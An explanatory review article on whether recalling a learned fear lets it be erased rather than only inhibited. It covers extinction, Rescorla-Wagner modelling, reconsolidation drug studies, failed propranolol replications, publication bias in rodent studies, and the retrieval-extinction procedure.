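# Memory reconsolidation: can a learned association be erased rather than inhibited?

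## What is the difference between erasing a learned association and inhibiting it?

Memory reconsolidation is the hypothesized process by which a stored memory becomes stable again after recall has made it unstable. Neuroscientists proposed it because some drugs weaken an animal's old memory when given just after a reminder, but not otherwise. If recall does make a memory changeable, a treatment given at the right moment might permanently remove a learned fear. That would matter for phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder, because relief from the usual treatment, repeated safe exposure to the feared thing, often does not last. Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they train a neural network to stop a behaviour and cannot tell whether it has lost the ability or merely stopped showing it.

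Erasing a learned association changes what is stored, so that the association can no longer be expressed or recovered. Inhibiting it leaves the association in place, but something learned later suppresses its expression. A rat that used to fear a tone and now ignores it behaves the same way in either case.

### Fear conditioning and extinction

In the standard experiment, a researcher puts a rat in a chamber, plays a tone, and follows the tone with a mild shock to the feet. After one or more pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze, stopping all movement except breathing. The tone is the conditioned stimulus (CS), a neutral cue that comes to predict an important event. The shock is the unconditioned stimulus (US), an event that matters to the animal without any training. Researchers measure the rat's fear by the share of time it spends freezing. Experiments on people usually compare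 the cue that predicts the shock (CS+) with a cue that no shock ever follows (CS-).

A new memory of this kind takes some hours to stabilize, a process called consolidation. Bellfy and Kwapis (2020) explain in *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* that drugs blocking protein synthesis can disrupt the memory during those hours but have little effect afterwards.

To reduce the fear, the researcher repeatedly plays the tone without the shock. Freezing declines and eventually stops. Both the procedure and the decline are called extinction, a term Pavlov (1927) favoured in *Conditioned Reflexes* because it did not commit him to any view of the mechanism.

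### What a simple learning rule predicts

The best-known mathematical account of conditioning is the rule that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. For a single cue it reads:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

Here V is the strength of the association between the CS and the US, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. The term λ is the greatest strength the US will support, so it is 1 when a shock occurs and 0 when none does. The learning rate αβ depends on how noticeable the two stimuli are. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the gap between what happens and what the animal expects.

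Suppose conditioning has brought V to 1, αβ is 0.3, and the shocks now stop. On the first trial without a shock, V changes by 0.3 × (0 − 1) = −0.3, which leaves it at 0.7. Each later trial removes 30% of what remains, so V falls to 0.49, then 0.34, and is near 0.03 after ten trials. V is the equation's only record of the past, so a rat in this state is almost the same as a rat that never heard the tone with a shock. On this version of the rule, extinction erases the association. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, call that prediction the model's main weakness and say researchers widely accept that it is wrong.

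### How extinguished responses come back

Pavlov had evidence against this rule decades before it existed. During a lecture, he sounded a metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes to a dog that had learned to expect food with the sound. He gave it no food, and by the last trial the dog took 13 seconds to begin salivating and produced 3 drops. When he tried the metronome again 23 minutes later, the dog began salivating after 5 seconds and produced 6 drops. This is spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished response with the passage of time alone. The demonstration was weak because Pavlov had stopped well short of full extinction, and a small disturbance in the audience had earlier raised the count from 5 drops to 7. But his laboratory also reduced salivation at the sight of meat powder to zero, and it returned on its own in half an hour to an hour.

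A stranger result from the same laboratory pointed more strongly to inhibition. Once a dog had stopped salivating at the sight of meat powder, the experimenters put weak acid in its mouth and waited about five minutes for the resulting flow of saliva to end. When they showed the meat powder again, the extinguished response was almost fully back, although the dog had learned nothing about meat from the acid. The recovery was brief. Zavadsky, one of Pavlov's co-workers, found a considerable response 40 seconds after the acid's effect on the glands had ended but hardly any after seven minutes. Pavlov concluded that extinction had set up an inhibitory process and that the acid had temporarily lifted it.

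Researchers have since identified three other ways a response can return besides spontaneous recovery, and *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews them all. One is renewal, in which a response returns when the surroundings change. In a 1989 experiment by Bouton and Swartzentruber, rats received eight pairings of a cue with shock in one chamber and then 84 presentations of the cue alone in another. Their fear had disappeared after about 20 presentations, but it came back when they met the cue in the original chamber, even though the single-cue rule, with the learning rate used above, gives a V of about one ten-trillionth after 84 trials. Fear can also return in a third chamber that the animal associates with neither phase, so leaving the place of extinction is enough to bring it back.

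Reinstatement is the return of extinguished fear after the unconditioned stimulus has occurred by itself. Pavlov had noticed that food or acid alone hastened the recovery of an extinguished reflex, and Rescorla and Heth studied the effect in 1975. In the usual version, as Bouton describes it, rats learn to fear a tone, undergo extinction, and later receive a few shocks without the tone. A day later, the tone frightens them again. Bouton's laboratory found that the extra shocks restored fear only when the rats received them in the chamber where they would be tested, and that the shocks did much less to raise fear of a cue that had never undergone extinction.

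In rapid reacquisition, an extinguished response returns quickly when the original pairings resume. Napier and colleagues reported in 1992 that rabbits relearned an extinguished eye-blink response significantly faster than rabbits learned the response to a new cue. Psychologists call this faster relearning "savings" and take it as a sign that part of the original learning survived extinction.

### Extinction as new learning

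Bouton argues that extinction gives the CS a second meaning and leaves the first in place. He compares an extinguished cue to an ambiguous word. People react differently to a shout of "Fire!" in a cinema than at a shooting range. Similarly, a tone that has meant both "shock" and "no shock" produces fear or calm depending on the context. Context includes much more than the physical chamber. When rats underwent extinction under a tranquilliser, their fear returned once they met the cue without the drug. Time can also act as a context, so Bouton treats spontaneous recovery as renewal at a later date.

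Bouton explains why fear returns more readily than calm by further assuming that animals store the first thing they learn about a cue as a general fact and the second as an exception tied to the place and time in which they learned it. He rules out the simpler idea that inhibitory learning is always tied to its context, because cues trained from the start as safety signals keep their effect in new surroundings. The best support for his view comes from experiments in which Brooks and Bouton presented a brief extra cue during extinction and again just before the final test. The cue reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal, as expected if the rats had kept what they learned in extinction but failed to retrieve it without the cue.

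Context is also the weak point of the theory, since almost anything can count as one. Gershman and colleagues object that nobody has settled what makes up a context or when a new one begins. The problem is greatest for spontaneous recovery, where the only change is the passage of time. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 242 articles in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* and still judged the mechanism of spontaneous recovery less clear than those of the other ways fear returns.

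Another reply to the recovery experiments keeps the Rescorla-Wagner rule but describes the situation better. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, point out that the chamber is also a cue, and that the full rule computes the prediction error from the summed strengths of all the cues present. A rat that undergoes extinction in a new chamber therefore learns about the tone and the chamber together. If both have a learning rate of 0.3, the figures are as follows.

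| Trials without shock | Tone, single-cue rule | Tone, with chamber as second cue | Chamber | Expected shock (tone + chamber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The chamber acquires a negative strength, which makes it a safety signal. Once its −0.50 cancels the tone's 0.50, the rat expects no shock, the prediction error is zero and learning stops. The tone still has half of its original association. In another chamber, the −0.50 is absent, so the tone again produces fear. In this example extinction is half unlearning and half inhibition, and the proportions depend on how much each cue's strength changes.

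The same arithmetic explains reinstatement, because shocks without the tone cancel the chamber's safety. Spontaneous recovery requires the extra assumption that negative strengths fade with time and positive ones do not. An experiment by Hendersen provides independent evidence for this assumption. After 35 days, a safety signal had lost some of its power, while fear of the danger signal was undiminished. The simple version of the model does not explain some other results. When researchers extinguished two cues in two different chambers and then swapped them, fear was greater in the mismatched pairings, even though both chambers were places of safety. To explain that, Paskewitz and colleagues have to let the model learn about particular combinations of cue and chamber, which brings it closer to Bouton's position.

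Both theories can explain much of the same behaviour, but they disagree about what remains in memory. For example, extinction in several chambers reduces renewal in a new one. Bouton attributes this to better retrieval, because the more places in which the animal has learned that the tone is safe, the more likely a new place is to resemble one of them. Paskewitz and colleagues attribute it to deeper unlearning, because each move removes the protection the last chamber gave the association and exposes more of it to error. Measuring how often a rat freezes therefore does not show which theory is right.

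### The brain circuit and the case for partial weakening

Physiology gives some independent support to the idea that extinction is new learning. Fear conditioning strengthens connections onto cells in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that drives fear responses. This strengthening depends on the NMDA receptor, a molecule on nerve cells that many kinds of learning require. Bouton notes that extinction also requires NMDA receptors in the amygdala, which suggests that the brain is learning something new there as well as, or instead of, erasing the original association.

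The new learning in extinction seems to involve the prefrontal cortex. Quirk and Mueller (2008) treat the return of extinguished responses as confirmation that extinction is new learning, and ask how its circuits interact with the memory of conditioning. In rats, the infralimbic cortex, a prefrontal region, excites inhibitory cells in the amygdala, which quieten the neurons that produce fear. The hippocampus supplies information about the context, which may be why the same tone can have different effects in different places. In people, the corresponding prefrontal area is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and Anderson and colleagues cite brain scans in which it responded more to the CS- than to the CS+ when experimenters tested for spontaneous recovery. This account of prefrontal control over the amygdala is somewhat too simple, because silencing the infralimbic cortex during extinction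 training impairs the learning, yet rats can go on showing extinguished behaviour later without that region.

The evidence also does not show that extinction leaves the original memory untouched. Bellfy and Kwapis stress that responses usually recover only in part, and that extinction produces synaptic changes resembling depotentiation, the reversal of an earlier strengthening. They think extinction probably alters some of the original memory while adding a new one. Human experiments have found partial recovery. In one that Bouton describes, students afraid of spiders faced a tarantula in a single session of graded exposure. A week later, about 30% of the distress they had lost returned in a new setting, compared with about 7.5% in the old one. In another, social drinkers who had grown used to the sight and smell of beer in one room regained 69% to 92% of their lost reactions in a different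 room.

Partial recovery is weak evidence of partial erasure, though. A new room shares many features with the old one, and those features may keep retrieving the memory of extinction and suppressing the response. Some of Bouton's rats responded as strongly on the first test of spontaneous recovery as they had at the end of conditioning, which is hard to reconcile with a large loss of the original memory. The synaptic evidence is more direct but mixed, because other studies have found that the connections supporting the fear memory are unchanged after extinction.

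### Three claims of erasure

A researcher who reports that a treatment has erased a fear may be making a claim about behaviour, the stored trace, or the speed of relearning. Different findings would refute each claim.

The behavioural claim is that the fear does not come back, so a single clear case of spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement after the treatment counts against it. If the fear does not return in tests for these effects, that is useful in a clinic, where a fear that never returns is as good as one that no longer exists. But it is poor evidence about whether the original memory is still stored, because an inhibitory memory that generalised to every place and time in the experiment would give the same result.

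To claim that a memory trace is gone, a researcher has to identify where it was and show that the change learning made there has reversed. It would count against the claim if the strengthened connections were still intact, or if directly stimulating the cells that were active during learning brought the fear back. Failing to find the trace is weaker evidence in the other direction, because the memory may depend on connections that nobody measured.

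The third claim is that the animal must learn the association again from the beginning, so any savings (faster learning the second time) would refute it. Relearning looks like the most practical test because it can detect remnants too weak to show in behaviour. Rapid relearning is good evidence that something remained, but slow relearning is ambiguous because the rat's memory of extinction can interfere with the new pairings. Bouton warns that relearning a fear can be slower than learning it for the first time, especially after many extinction trials, even when other tests show that the original memory survives.

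Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, rely heavily on this test. They taught mice that each of two tones brought sugar water half the time, and measured anticipatory licking. One group then heard tone A without sugar until the licking stopped. The other group had the same unrewarded trials mixed with trials on which tone B still brought sugar, so these mice also got sugar that tone A had not preceded. When tone A brought sugar again, the mice with ordinary extinction relearned within a few trials. The others took about as long as they had at first, and 40% of them never relearned. Both groups relearned tone B quickly after ordinary extinction, so the second group had no general difficulty with learning.

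Jeong and colleagues call the result erasure. Mice whose association has been erased should relearn it as fast as they first learned it, but in a later experiment, control mice given the same treatment relearned more slowly. Jeong and colleagues suggest that mice that have truly unlearned an association may hesitate to act on it again. The mice may instead have remembered that tone A had stopped meaning anything, which would slow relearning whether or not the original association remained.

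## What happens to a stable memory when it is retrieved?

The idea that recall can unsettle an old memory came from experiments on amnesia. In 1968 Misanin, Miller and Lewis trained rats to fear a sound, waited a day, and briefly played the sound again without a foot shock. Immediately afterwards they passed a current through the rats' brains to cause a convulsion. As Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) recount in *How Fear Memory is Updated*, this produced amnesia for the fear, whereas a convulsion without the reminder did not. Psychologists already knew that a convulsion could wipe out a very recent memory, but a day-old memory should have been safe. Bellfy and Kwapis write that researchers largely forgot the result until 2000.

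Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, tried the same idea with a more precise treatment. They infused anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, directly into the lateral and basal nuclei of the amygdala, where they believed the brain stores learned fear. Rats heard a tone followed by a shock. A day later they heard the tone once, by itself, in an unfamiliar chamber, and immediately received either anisomycin or an inactive fluid. When the researchers played the tone again on the third day, the rats that had received anisomycin froze much less than the others. The drug worked just as well when the memory was two weeks old.

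The controls make the experiment persuasive. Rats that received anisomycin without hearing the tone were still afraid the next day, so the drug does not damage the amygdala or its stored memories in general. Waiting six hours between the tone and the infusion also left the fear intact, so the process triggered by the tone had ended by then. Rats tested only a few hours after the infusion still froze, so the drug had not stopped them from recognising the tone or freezing. The fear disappeared only later, much as it does when anisomycin follows the original training. Nader and colleagues concluded that retrieval returns a consolidated memory to an unstable state, and that the brain must make new proteins to stabilise it again.

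Later drug studies mostly agree about the timing. Chen and colleagues list an experiment in which a drug that blocks stress hormone receptors in the amygdala weakened a fear memory when researchers gave it right after retrieval, but had no effect six hours later. But a drug that blocks a type of serotonin receptor in the hippocampus did nothing immediately after retrieval and weakened the memory when researchers waited three hours.

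Anisomycin given after a reminder can also preserve a learned response instead of weakening it. In *Intra-Amygdala Anisomycin Blocks the Reconsolidation of Briefly Reactivated or Extinguished Auditory Fear Memories*, LeDoux, Duvarci and Nader mention an experiment in which animals that had learned to avoid a taste kept avoiding it strongly because the drug blocked the consolidation of extinction. A reminder without the shock or illness is also an extinction trial, so an amnesic drug can disrupt either the original memory or the new extinction memory.

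The finding is not limited to fear memories. In Bellfy and Kwapis's laboratory, mice learned the positions of two identical objects and a day later found that one had moved. Anisomycin delivered to the hippocampus after the second session impaired their memory of both the original positions and the new one. The second session also activated largely the same neurons as the first, as expected if the mice were revising a memory rather than forming a separate one.

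### The proposed molecular steps

Most accounts divide reconsolidation into destabilisation, which makes the memory changeable, and restabilisation, which fixes it again. The drug anisomycin interferes with restabilisation. Researchers can therefore test a suspected step in destabilisation by blocking it with a second drug and also giving anisomycin. If the memory survives, the blocked step must have been necessary to make it vulnerable. This is better evidence than measuring what rises or falls in brain tissue when a memory is retrieved, which shows only a correlation.

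The process seems to begin at the synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. The receiving neuron has AMPA receptors, which carry most of the signal, and NMDA receptors, which let in the calcium that starts lasting changes. Bellfy and Kwapis cite several studies in which drugs that block NMDA receptors prevented destabilisation, and the memory stayed as it was, with nothing new added. These drugs usually have to be present before retrieval, which suggests the receptors act at the start of the process.

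NMDA receptors may be needed again later, though. Chen and colleagues list one study in which the NMDA blocker MK-801 left rats with more fear when given before retrieval, and another in which it left mice with less fear when given afterwards. The simplest explanation is that the receptors contribute to both destabilisation and restabilisation, so an early dose protects the memory and a late one harms it. If so, an NMDA blocker's effect on a memory is not evidence about destabilisation unless we know when the drug was given.

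The next step is an exchange of AMPA receptors. At a settled synapse, most of them contain a component called GluA2, which keeps calcium out and makes the receptor stable. After retrieval, receptors without GluA2, which let calcium in and are less stable, temporarily replace them. When researchers prevented neurons in the amygdala from withdrawing GluA2 from the synapse, fear memories no longer updated after retrieval. Blocking all AMPA receptors has given less consistent results. It prevented updating in some experiments, but Mamou and colleagues found in 2006 that the memory still destabilised. Destabilisation may depend on which receptors are at the synapse rather than on how much signal passes through them.

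Neurons also break down proteins after retrieval. They tag proteins with chains of a small protein called ubiquitin, and a structure called the proteasome then breaks down the tagged proteins. Lee and colleagues showed in 2008 that the number of these chains rises when an animal retrieves a memory. They also used the two-drug method and found that anisomycin no longer caused amnesia when they blocked the proteasome. This is some of the best evidence for a separate destabilisation step.

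In 2010, a different researcher, Jonathan Lee, tested whether animals need the same protein breakdown to add something to a memory. He let animals get to know a chamber and later gave them a shock as soon as they re-entered it, so that they had to attach the shock to their existing memory of the chamber. When he used a drug to block the proteasome in the hippocampus after the shock, the animals froze less in the chamber the next day. The drug prevented a fear from forming in this experiment but protected a memory in the earlier one. Both results make sense if protein breakdown opens a memory to change of any kind.

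The exchange of AMPA receptors probably comes before protein breakdown, because preventing the withdrawal of GluA2 also prevented the rise in a marker of breakdown. CaMKII, an enzyme activated by calcium, may connect the two. Jarome and colleagues found in 2016 that blocking CaMKII stopped the usual rise in proteasome activity and kept the memory stable. This result suggests that CaMKII acts before the proteasome, although Bellfy and Kwapis conclude from it that CaMKII acts after.

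Restabilisation needs new proteins, but not all the same ones as consolidation. In a 2004 experiment described by Bellfy and Kwapis, Lee and colleagues found that rats needed the protein BDNF to consolidate a memory but not to reconsolidate it, and that the reverse was true of Zif268, a protein that switches other genes on. Researchers disagree about whether cells must also make new RNA copies of genes. Some have disrupted fear memories by blocking this copying in the amygdala, while Parsons and colleagues found that only protein synthesis was necessary, which would mean that cells can use RNA they already have.

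| Proposed step | Kind of evidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| NMDA receptors respond to the reminder | Intervention | Blocking them beforehand usually keeps the memory stable |
| Dopamine receptors respond to the reminder | Intervention, in object memory | Blocking one class before new information prevents destabilisation; blocking it afterwards does not |
| The GluA1 part of AMPA receptors gains a phosphate group | Correlation | The change appears after retrieval |
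| Receptors without GluA2 replace those with it | Correlation and intervention | Preventing the withdrawal of GluA2 prevents updating |
| The proteasome breaks down proteins | Correlation and intervention | Blocking it makes anisomycin harmless |
| Protein breakdown loosens the synapse | Inference | Researchers infer the loosening from the effects of the drugs |
| New proteins restabilise the memory | Intervention | Blocking protein synthesis after retrieval causes amnesia |

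The interventions were tested in different tasks and different parts of the brain, and nobody has shown the whole sequence in a single memory. The interpretation of the last row is also disputable, because amnesia after anisomycin sometimes fades and may in some cases be a failure to retrieve a memory that still exists.

### Propranolol in people

Anisomycin is too toxic to give to people at the doses that cause amnesia in animals. Propranolol, a common drug for high blood pressure, is safe and might have a similar effect. It blocks the beta-adrenergic receptors, through which adrenaline and noradrenaline act, and signals from these receptors help to start protein synthesis. Propranolol had already caused amnesia in rats when researchers gave it after a reminder.

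Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet of the University of Amsterdam tried it on volunteers in 2009. On the first day they showed each person two pictures of spiders and followed one of them with a mild shock to the wrist. On the second day each person took 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo, then saw that picture once without a shock. On the third day the researchers measured fear by how hard people blinked at a sudden loud noise, since people blink harder when they are afraid. People who had taken the placebo still startled more at the picture paired with the shock than at the other one. People who had taken propranolol did not, and a few unexpected shocks did not bring the difference back. They could still say which picture predicted the shock, so the drug seemed to have removed the fear but not the knowledge.

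The Amsterdam laboratory later reported several more successes, including effects that lasted and carried over to new surroundings. It also reported the first prominent failure. *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* (Bos, Beckers and Kindt, 2014) describes 44 students who followed almost the same procedure as the propranolol group of 2009. The drug lowered their blood pressure as expected, but on the third day they still startled more at the picture paired with shocks than at the safe one. After the first 24 participants, the researchers told the other 20 that a shock would follow the picture "in most cases" instead of "sometimes", to make the absence of a shock more surprising, but the result was the same.

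There was no placebo group, because the researchers had meant to demonstrate a familiar effect before studying its limits. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a small benefit from propranolol, but it does show that the drug did not eliminate the fear. The participants' startle response also failed to extinguish. After a dozen presentations without a shock, they still reacted more to the picture that had been paired with a shock, although they had largely stopped expecting one. Bos and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the difference between the two pictures less firmly than those in earlier experiments.

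*In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, a 2017 paper with data from the same university, reports another failure with a procedure much like the successful ones. According to the paper, neither differences in method nor the known limits on reconsolidation easily explain the failure.

Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019), at a laboratory in Leuven, Belgium, ran a more rigorous test, reported in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*. They registered their plan in advance, and neither participants nor experimenters knew who was taking which pill. They divided 60 people into four equal groups. On the second day, three groups saw the shock-paired picture once, then two of them took propranolol and the third took a placebo. The fourth group took propranolol without seeing the picture. One of the propranolol groups took the drug again before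 the final test, so that the researchers could see whether any amnesia would lift when people returned to the same drugged state.

The experiment found no amnesia to reverse, since all four groups began the final test startling more at the picture paired with shock than at the safe one, by a similar amount. Unexpected shocks after extinction also brought the startle response back in all four. Propranolol only affected the group that took it again on the last day, whose members startled less at everything, including the safe picture. This was a direct effect of the drug on the reflex, which an experiment without this comparison could mistake for a change in memory if the drug were still in the body at the test.

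Chalkia and colleagues had paired the picture with a shock on all six trials and told people to expect this, so a picture without a shock should have surprised them. But the reminder may not have worked well. On the second day, people expected the shock but did not show much fear of it, since they did not reliably startle more at the picture paired with the shock than at the noise alone. A memory that people retrieve only weakly might not destabilise.

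The most recent of these failures is *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022), which repeated an earlier Amsterdam experiment by Sevenster and colleagues, not the 2009 study. That experiment found that propranolol removed fear after a reminder that contradicted people's expectations once, but not after one that did so several times or not at all. The new study gave 91 people one of these three reminders and then propranolol. Its reminders worked better than those in the earlier failures. People clearly startled at the image that had been paired with a shock, so they had retrieved the fear.

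The drug again made no difference. On the first trial of the final test, the data favoured no difference between the three groups by about ten to one. That comparison is hard to interpret, however, because none of the groups still startled more at the image paired with shocks than at the safe one, so there was no difference between the images for the drug to reduce. People had become more afraid of the safe image, rather than less afraid of the shocked one. After three unexpected shocks, the difference between the images returned in all three groups, including the one in which propranolol should have removed it. Stemerding and colleagues had replaced pictures of a spider and a gun with coloured patterns and explained the pattern of shocks more clearly, because people in pilot work had not learned to tell the original pictures apart well enough.

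The failed human experiments are good evidence that 40 mg of propranolol and a single reminder do not dependably remove a learned fear. They are weaker evidence that the treatment never works, because only one of the three larger experiments, by Chalkia and colleagues, had a placebo group, and the basic learning was poor in the other two.

### Failed replications and publication bias in rodent studies

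The propranolol studies relied on animal findings that seemed solid. The Leuven group also tested those findings, and Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2021) bring the results together in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*. They used midazolam, a sedative that researchers had often reported to cause amnesia when given after a reminder. In these experiments, a rat receives a shock in a chamber. The next day it goes back into the chamber for a few minutes without a shock, then gets an injection of midazolam or salt water. A day later, the researchers measure how much it freezes there.

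The group made seven attempts to replicate published experiments exactly. One of the original experimenters, who had joined the group, carried out some of the attempts, and three took place in the original laboratory.

| Who ran the experiment | In the original laboratory | In another laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The original experimenter | Amnesia in 2 of 2 | Amnesia in 0 of 2 |
| Someone else | Amnesia in 0 of 1 | Amnesia in 0 of 2 |

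Amnesia occurred only when the original experimenter worked in the original place. The successful attempts show that the published result was not a fluke of one experiment. But if the effect depends on who runs the experiment and where, some unknown factor besides the drug and the reminder is contributing to it. Possible factors include the original experimenter's handling of the animals, the local supplier's rats or an unnoticed habit in scoring.

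Most of these attempts had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the smallest in the original studies, but those original effects were very large. With 12 to 20 rats in each, the experiments would usually have missed a moderate effect. Pooling them makes smaller effects easier to detect. Across 27 midazolam experiments on 324 rats, including looser replications as well as exact ones, the average Hedges' g (the difference between the two groups in standard deviations) was 0.04, so the drug made almost no difference. The 33 published comparisons that Schroyens and colleagues list from other laboratories have a median of 2.52, and 26 of them came from two research groups at the same university in Argentina.

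A gap this wide suggested that other laboratories also had unpublished failures. Schroyens and colleagues registered a plan and searched for every study of rats or mice in which a drug given around the time of a reminder was meant to cause amnesia for fear of a place. They kept only studies of the four most common drugs, which were anisomycin, midazolam, propranolol and MK-801. Two researchers who did not know the results then removed experiments where amnesia would not be expected, such as those testing memories more than a week old. This left 95 comparisons from 52 papers, with 1,896 animals. About 80% of the comparisons were statistically significant, and only one paper reported an overall failure.

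The test for bias relies on small experiments being less precise than large ones. If researchers publish everything, the results of small experiments should scatter widely but evenly around the average. If they don't publish failures, low results will be missing from the small experiments, and the effects in those experiments will appear larger than in the big ones. Schroyens and colleagues found this lopsided pattern, and the odds of its arising by chance were below one in a thousand. The gap was where non-significant results should have been, and an unusual number of results lay close to the threshold of significance.

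A laboratory that regularly gets large effects may sensibly use fewer animals, which would link small experiments with large effects and produce a lopsided pattern without any bias. Schroyens and colleagues therefore adjusted for the research group and the drug, and the pattern remained. It depended heavily on the midazolam studies, and was weaker, though still significant, without them. For anisomycin and propranolol separately, the pattern disappeared once they adjusted for differences between research groups, and for MK-801 there was no such pattern even before that adjustment. The evidence of bias is therefore strongest for midazolam and much less certain for anisomycin, the drug on which the theory was built.

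Schroyens and colleagues also asked researchers in the field for unpublished results. They obtained 12 comparisons, less than half of the unpublished data they were told about, and about 20% of these were significant. Three research groups said they had suitable experiments, some of them extensive, but declined to share them. The 12 comparisons may not be typical, but they are hard to reconcile with a literature in which four out of five attempts succeed.

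The analysis was designed to detect bias, so it does not estimate the average effect after correction for bias. Schroyens and colleagues conclude that the amnesia is far less robust than it appears in the literature, but they do not claim that it is unreal or question the honesty of the published experiments. The Leuven group also failed to find the amnesia in rats that had learned to fear a tone. This is closer to what Nader and colleagues did, though the attempts in the published analysis did not involve infusing anisomycin into the amygdala.

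### Did the reminder destabilise the memory?

Researchers who accept reconsolidation argue that the reminders in all of these failed experiments may not have destabilised the memory. A drug can block restabilisation only if the reminder has first destabilised the memory. Molecular work supports this explanation by showing that an animal can retrieve a memory without destabilising it. For example, when rats saw only objects they already knew, anisomycin had no effect on their memory, but when one of the objects was new, the drug impaired their memory of the old objects as well.

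Because fear was undiminished the next day, Bos and colleagues infer that destabilisation did not occur. But if researchers judge whether a memory became unstable only by whether fear later declines, no result can count against the theory. Stemerding and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that the treatment works only if destabilisation and restabilisation both go as planned, and that researchers cannot observe either one separately in people.

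The researchers did measure surprise indirectly, through people's expectations of a shock. A reminder that contradicts what people expect should lower those expectations, as it had in the original experiment. In the replication, average expectations did not fall, which supports the view that the reminder failed to surprise anyone. But 13 of the 31 people in the crucial group did lower their expectations, and they kept as much fear as the other 18. The subgroup is small and the researchers chose it after the experiment, but only this comparison could have confirmed the explanation from these data, and it did not.

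Animal researchers can at least check whether the choice of drug explains such failures. *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* reports a series of experiments in which propranolol did not dependably reduce fear. The researchers changed the injection volume and tried to create memories that would be more sensitive to the drug, but neither helped. They then repeated the procedure with anisomycin, which did not reduce fear either. An unpublished student project cited by Schroyens and colleagues used cycloheximide, another drug that stops protein synthesis. The dose impaired memory when rats received it just after training, but it had no effect after a reminder in four experiments with different shock strengths and reminder lengths.

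So the drug was active but did not affect the memory. The reminders may have failed to destabilise the memory, or retrieved memories may seldom need new proteins at all, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The first would be more convincing if the theory could be used to predict which reminders will work. Schroyens and colleagues had restricted their analysis to conditions that researchers in the field regard as favourable, and the size of the effect still varied greatly between experiments, even after they allowed for the drug and the laboratory.

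Researchers could settle this in rodents by giving a group of animals the reminder, then examining the amygdala of some for AMPA receptor exchange and increased protein breakdown, and giving the rest anisomycin. If the drug failed and the markers were absent, the result would support the theory. If the markers were present, defenders of the theory could no longer explain the drug's failure by saying that the reminder had not destabilised the memory.

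## Does extinction after retrieval stop fear from returning in rats?

In the drug studies, researchers tried to stop a retrieved memory from stabilising again. Monfils, Cowansage and colleagues (2009), in *Extinction-reconsolidation boundaries*, tried to rewrite the memory while it was unstable, using only tones. They reasoned that if recall makes a fear memory changeable for a few hours, extinction training during those hours might alter that memory instead of adding a second one that competes with it. Their procedure, now called retrieval-extinction, consists of one presentation of the cue, a pause, and then ordinary extinction.

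Myers and colleagues had already found that rats regained less fear when extinction began an hour after conditioning, before the memory had consolidated, than when it began a day later. Ponnusamy, Zhuravka and colleagues (2016) point out in *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* that this is of little use to patients, who seldom reach a therapist within an hour of a trauma. But a reminder might make the memory unstable again at any later date, so that extinction could have the same effect.

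### The 2009 experiments

According to the summary by Schaeffer (2021), in *Extinction-Reconsolidation Boundaries*, Monfils and colleagues paired a tone with a shock three times. A day later, every rat had the same amount of extinction, hearing the tone 19 times without a shock. One group heard all 19 tones in a single session. Four other groups heard one tone, waited 10 minutes, one hour, six hours or 24 hours, and then heard the remaining 18.

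The researchers tested the rats the next day and again a month later. Rats that had waited 10 minutes or an hour froze about as little after a month as they had at the end of extinction. Fear recovered in the other three groups.

Further experiments compared a one-hour pause with no pause. To test renewal, the researchers returned rats to the chamber where they had first received shocks. To test reinstatement, they gave the rats five shocks without the tone. In both tests, fear came back after ordinary extinction but not after retrieval-extinction.

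Relearning was tested in two more experiments. In one, rats received a single new pairing of tone and shock, and those that had undergone retrieval-extinction showed less fear afterwards than those that had undergone ordinary extinction. In the other, rats received five new pairings, and the retrieval-extinction group acquired less fear than both the ordinary extinction group and rats that had never learned to fear the tone.

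Monfils and colleagues had two main reasons to think that they had changed the original memory. First, they found no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement, which are the usual evidence that a fear survives extinction. Second, the timing matched the drug experiments. Extinction had no lasting effect when it began six hours after the reminder, and anisomycin had no effect when Nader and colleagues gave it after the same delay. The groups with long pauses are a good control because they show that splitting extinction into two sessions is not enough to stop fear from returning.

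The researchers described the change in more than one way. In a conference abstract the year before, *Behavioral blockade of reconsolidation prevents return of fear*, Monfils, Cowansage and colleagues (2008) claimed that the procedure "blocks reconsolidation", which would make it a substitute for anisomycin. The later review *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect* proposes instead that the memory restabilises but now links the tone with no fear. The relearning results fit the second hypothesis better, because rats that had simply lost the memory should have relearned the fear as fast as rats that had never had it. The rats given extinction after retrieval relearned it more slowly, although inhibition can also slow relearning.

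### Why should a pause matter?

The effect seems odd because the first tone of an ordinary extinction session is also a reminder. If one tone destabilises the memory, the later tones should all fall inside the reconsolidation window, and ordinary extinction should rewrite the fear memory too.

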